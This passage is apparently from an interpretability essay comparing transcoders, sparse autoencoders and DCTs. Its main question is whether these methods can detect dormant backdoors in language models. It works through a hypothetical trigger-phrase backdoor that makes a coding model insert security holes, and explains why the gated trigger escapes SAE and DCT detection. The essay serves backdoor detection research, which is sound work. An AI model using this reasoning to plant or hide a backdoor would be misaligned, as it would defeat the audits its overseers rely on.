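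According to the study's notes, 16 of the interpretable SAE latents but only 6 of the interpretable transcoder latents appeared to be active on a single token regardless of context. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 150. Without those latents, the transcoder has 35 interpretable latents and the SAE has 22. A latent for one token is easy to name, but it adds little to what the text already shows. However, the comparison covered only one layer of one model and wasn't designed to measure this difference.

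Dunefsky and colleagues also compared how well transcoders and SAEs could stand in for the MLP in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, with the SAEs trained on the MLP's output. They measured the average number of active latents and the model's cross-entropy on 3.2 million tokens at several strengths of the sparsity penalty. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to grow with model size. This is slightly surprising, because the SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct, while the transcoder has to compute it. Tuning may partly explain the result, because the researchers chose the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both. They say that other settings might have put the SAEs ahead.

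Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) ran the larger test in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on the same data for Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and used the language model Llama 3.1 70B in place of human raters. The rater model wrote a description of a latent from passages where the latent was active, then used only that description to predict where else it was active. The score was the accuracy of these predictions. Transcoder latents scored significantly higher than sparse autoencoder latents. The two methods performed about equally on sparse probing and feature absorption.

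Paulo and colleagues found a clear difference where Dunefsky and colleagues did not, possibly only because they scored more latents, which gave their test more power. But the SAEs in the two studies also encoded different activations. In the blind rating by Dunefsky and colleagues, the SAE encoded the MLP's input, as the transcoder did. They chose this deliberately, because a latent's activity depends only on its encoder. The SAEs of Paulo and colleagues encoded the MLP's output. Their result could therefore mean that readable features are easier to find in the MLP's input, rather than that predicting the update produces better ones. Scoring an SAE on the input, an SAE on the output and a transcoder in one experiment would separate the two explanations.

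The automated score also measures only whether the passages that activate a latent share a describable property, so a dictionary full of single-token latents could score very well. It does not test whether a transcoder computes the update in the way the MLP does. The best evidence on that is still the comparison in *Sparse Transformer*, where the transcoder did better than the SAE.

### The coverage argument

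No amount of tuning would fix the problem that Mack raises, which concerns the SAE's training data. Mack's argument for DCTs is roughly this:

1. SAE training does not reward representing a feature that is never active in its data.
2. Some features that matter are dormant in any data we are likely to have.
3. A method that perturbs the model can find them anyway.

The first premise follows from the loss, and it extends to features that are merely rare. Take a feature that is active at strength $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and has no overlap with the others. Without a latent for it, the squared error on those tokens is $a^2$. With one, the shrinkage formula gives an activation of $a - \lambda/2$, and the error and penalty together come to $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. The average saving is therefore

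$$p\,\big(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)^2.$$

At $p = 0$ the saving is zero, and a latent reserved for the feature could have reduced the error elsewhere. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 5 that appears on one token in a million saves 0.00002, while a feature of strength 1 that appears on one token in a hundred saves 0.0025, over a hundred times as much. An SAE of limited width will learn the weaker, more frequent feature first.

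Barez and colleagues report that frequent, clear features tend to recur when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, while rare ones vary a lot. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) uses a learned rotation to turn SAE decoder directions into steering vectors for features that are too rare to show up in its measurements or that the chosen SAE lacks. This method still requires some SAE at that layer to contain the feature.

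The second premise is certainly true of models that someone has tampered with. For example, a coding model could have a backdoor that makes it insert a security hole whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase. In this example, layer 8 writes a feature of strength $b$ when the phrase appears, and an MLP in layer 14 writes "insert a security hole" with strength $\max(0, b - 1)$. Outsiders don't know the phrase, so it never occurs in an SAE's training text, and $b$ is zero on every token of that text. An SAE at layer 10 will have no latent for the phrase. An SAE at layer 20 might have a latent for security holes, since ordinary code contains some, but nobody could tell from it that a phrase can trigger them.

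A DCT from layer 10 to layer 20 doesn't need an example of the trigger phrase. On any coding prompt, adding a vector of length 2 in the trigger's direction gives the "insert a security hole" feature a strength of 1. So the third premise, that a perturbation can reveal the backdoor, is correct.

It is less clear whether training would ever reach that perturbation. The slope is zero at $b = 0$, so the Jacobian that supplies the starting directions contains no information about the trigger. Any overlap between those directions and the trigger is then due to chance, and in 4,096 dimensions the best of 512 random directions has an overlap of about 0.05. At $R = 2$, that overlap raises $b$ to only 0.1, far below the threshold of 1, so the response along the trigger is still zero and training gets no gradient toward it. Real MLPs mostly use smooth functions whose slope below the threshold is small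 but not zero, which would provide some gradient. But if the model relies on such gates to ignore small, accidental readings, that gradient may be weak compared with the effect of everything else the slice responds to. The third premise therefore depends on how strongly the gate responds below its threshold.

The password-locked maths model may not show that a DCT can find dormant features, even though none of the DCT's training prompts contained the password. In Mack's sketch of the circuit, a feature for "no password" suppresses the ability, and that feature would be active on every ordinary prompt. The DCT may therefore have found a way to switch off something active, which is easier than finding something dormant. An SAE could miss this feature too, for a reason outside the coverage argument. If the feature has the same strength everywhere, the SAE can absorb it into the decoder's constant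 term and never give it a latent.

### Wider data

Widening the SAE's data, an obvious reply to Mack, is practical only for short triggers. A large body of text contains nearly every individual word, but covering longer triggers soon becomes infeasible, since three words from a vocabulary of 20,000 make eight trillion possible phrases.

The reply is much stronger if different backdoors use some of the same features. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) argues that they do, even when the triggers, behaviours and ways of planting the backdoor differ. It identifies SAE latents that independently trained backdoors have in common, then suppresses them on prompts with a trigger and amplifies them on prompts without one. It also tests whether a simple classifier built on these latents can detect a backdoor absent from its training data. If the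 sharing is general, researchers could plant backdoors and include the triggered text in the SAE's training data. The SAE could then learn features that an unknown backdoor also uses, without researchers having to guess its trigger phrase. A backdoor from a clever attacker, or one that arose by accident, might not share those features.

Someone who has the model from before the tampering can also compare the two models. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SAEs on the activation differences between a fine-tuned model and its base model, rather than between layers. These SAEs scored 0.40 on a measure of how well they isolated a backdoor, while crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02. But if the two models behave alike until the trigger phrase appears, the differences will show little unless the data contains the phrase, so this method doesn't remove the coverage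 problem either.

### False alarms

The other reply is that a perturbation may find directions that no real input produces. This is a serious problem for an audit, because a clean coding model probably also has directions that make it write security holes, so finding one does not show that anybody planted a backdoor. An auditor would have to search for a prompt that makes the direction active, and a failed search would not show that no such prompt exists. Still, checking 512 suspicious directions is feasible, and a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed backdoor. That seems a good reason to run a DCT in addition to an SAE, but a weak reason to replace the SAE.

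Feeding a DCT direction into an SAE to see which latents it activates can mislead. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) tries to explain why. It cites a study of GPT-2 XL in which some of the SAE features found in a steering vector looked irrelevant to the behaviour, and removing such features sometimes made the vector work better. One reason is that SAE activations cannot be negative, so if a direction means "more of feature 1 and less of feature 2", the SAE cannot properly represent "less of feature 2". A steering vector may also have a much smaller norm than the activations on which the SAE learned its thresholds.

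### DCTs and SAEs on the same task

No well-known work compares DCTs and SAEs on the same task. Mack says DCTs should be compared with SAEs but does not make the comparison. The closest available comparison is in *Beyond Linear Steering*, which compares DCTs with contrastive activation addition. That method takes pairs of prompts, one with the wanted behaviour and one with its opposite, and averages the differences between their activations. Because it needs labelled examples, the comparison provides little evidence about which unsupervised method finds more.

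The password-locked model would be a good place to start. One could train an SAE at layer 10 on ordinary text and on maths problems without the password, then steer with its latents. The SAE and a set of random directions should each get 512 candidates, as the DCT did, and the same 32 problems for choosing among them. An even better test would use a backdoor whose trigger feature really is dormant.

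Such a test also needs a rule for setting the steering strength, because two vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), which trains a dictionary to predict the next layer's sparse code, compares steering methods at an equal shift in the model's output probabilities. The same rule would suit a comparison of DCTs and SAEs.

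### Doubts about SAEs in practice

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning* also repeats a common complaint about SAEs, that features trained for reconstruction need not be useful for steering. This complaint largely doesn't apply to DCTs, because they select directions only by their effect on later activations, although that effect may be unwanted. It does apply to transcoders, because their loss counts every error in the MLP's output equally, whether or not a later layer uses that part.

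SAEs may be unnecessary when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable in that case, and they see SAEs as better suited to open-ended exploration. They advise researchers to test SAEs against other baselines in safety-critical work.

This applies to DCTs at least as much. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, a method trained on labelled examples beat DCTs in almost every comparison. Most of the successes in Mack's experiments also used labels at the last step, to pick the best of 512 directions. Anyone with 32 labelled problems could have used them to build a steering vector directly, so DCTs have to beat that baseline. DCTs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows which behaviour to look for, but it is hard to measure how well a method finds unexpected behaviours.

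SAE features are also unstable. Often more than half of them change when only the random starting point does, and transcoders have a similar problem. Whether DCTs have it too is unknown. Mack trained them on ten shuffles of the data but reported only how well the best directions scored, not whether the same directions recurred. One could test this in about a minute by training two DCTs on the same prompts, from different random projections, and matching their directions.
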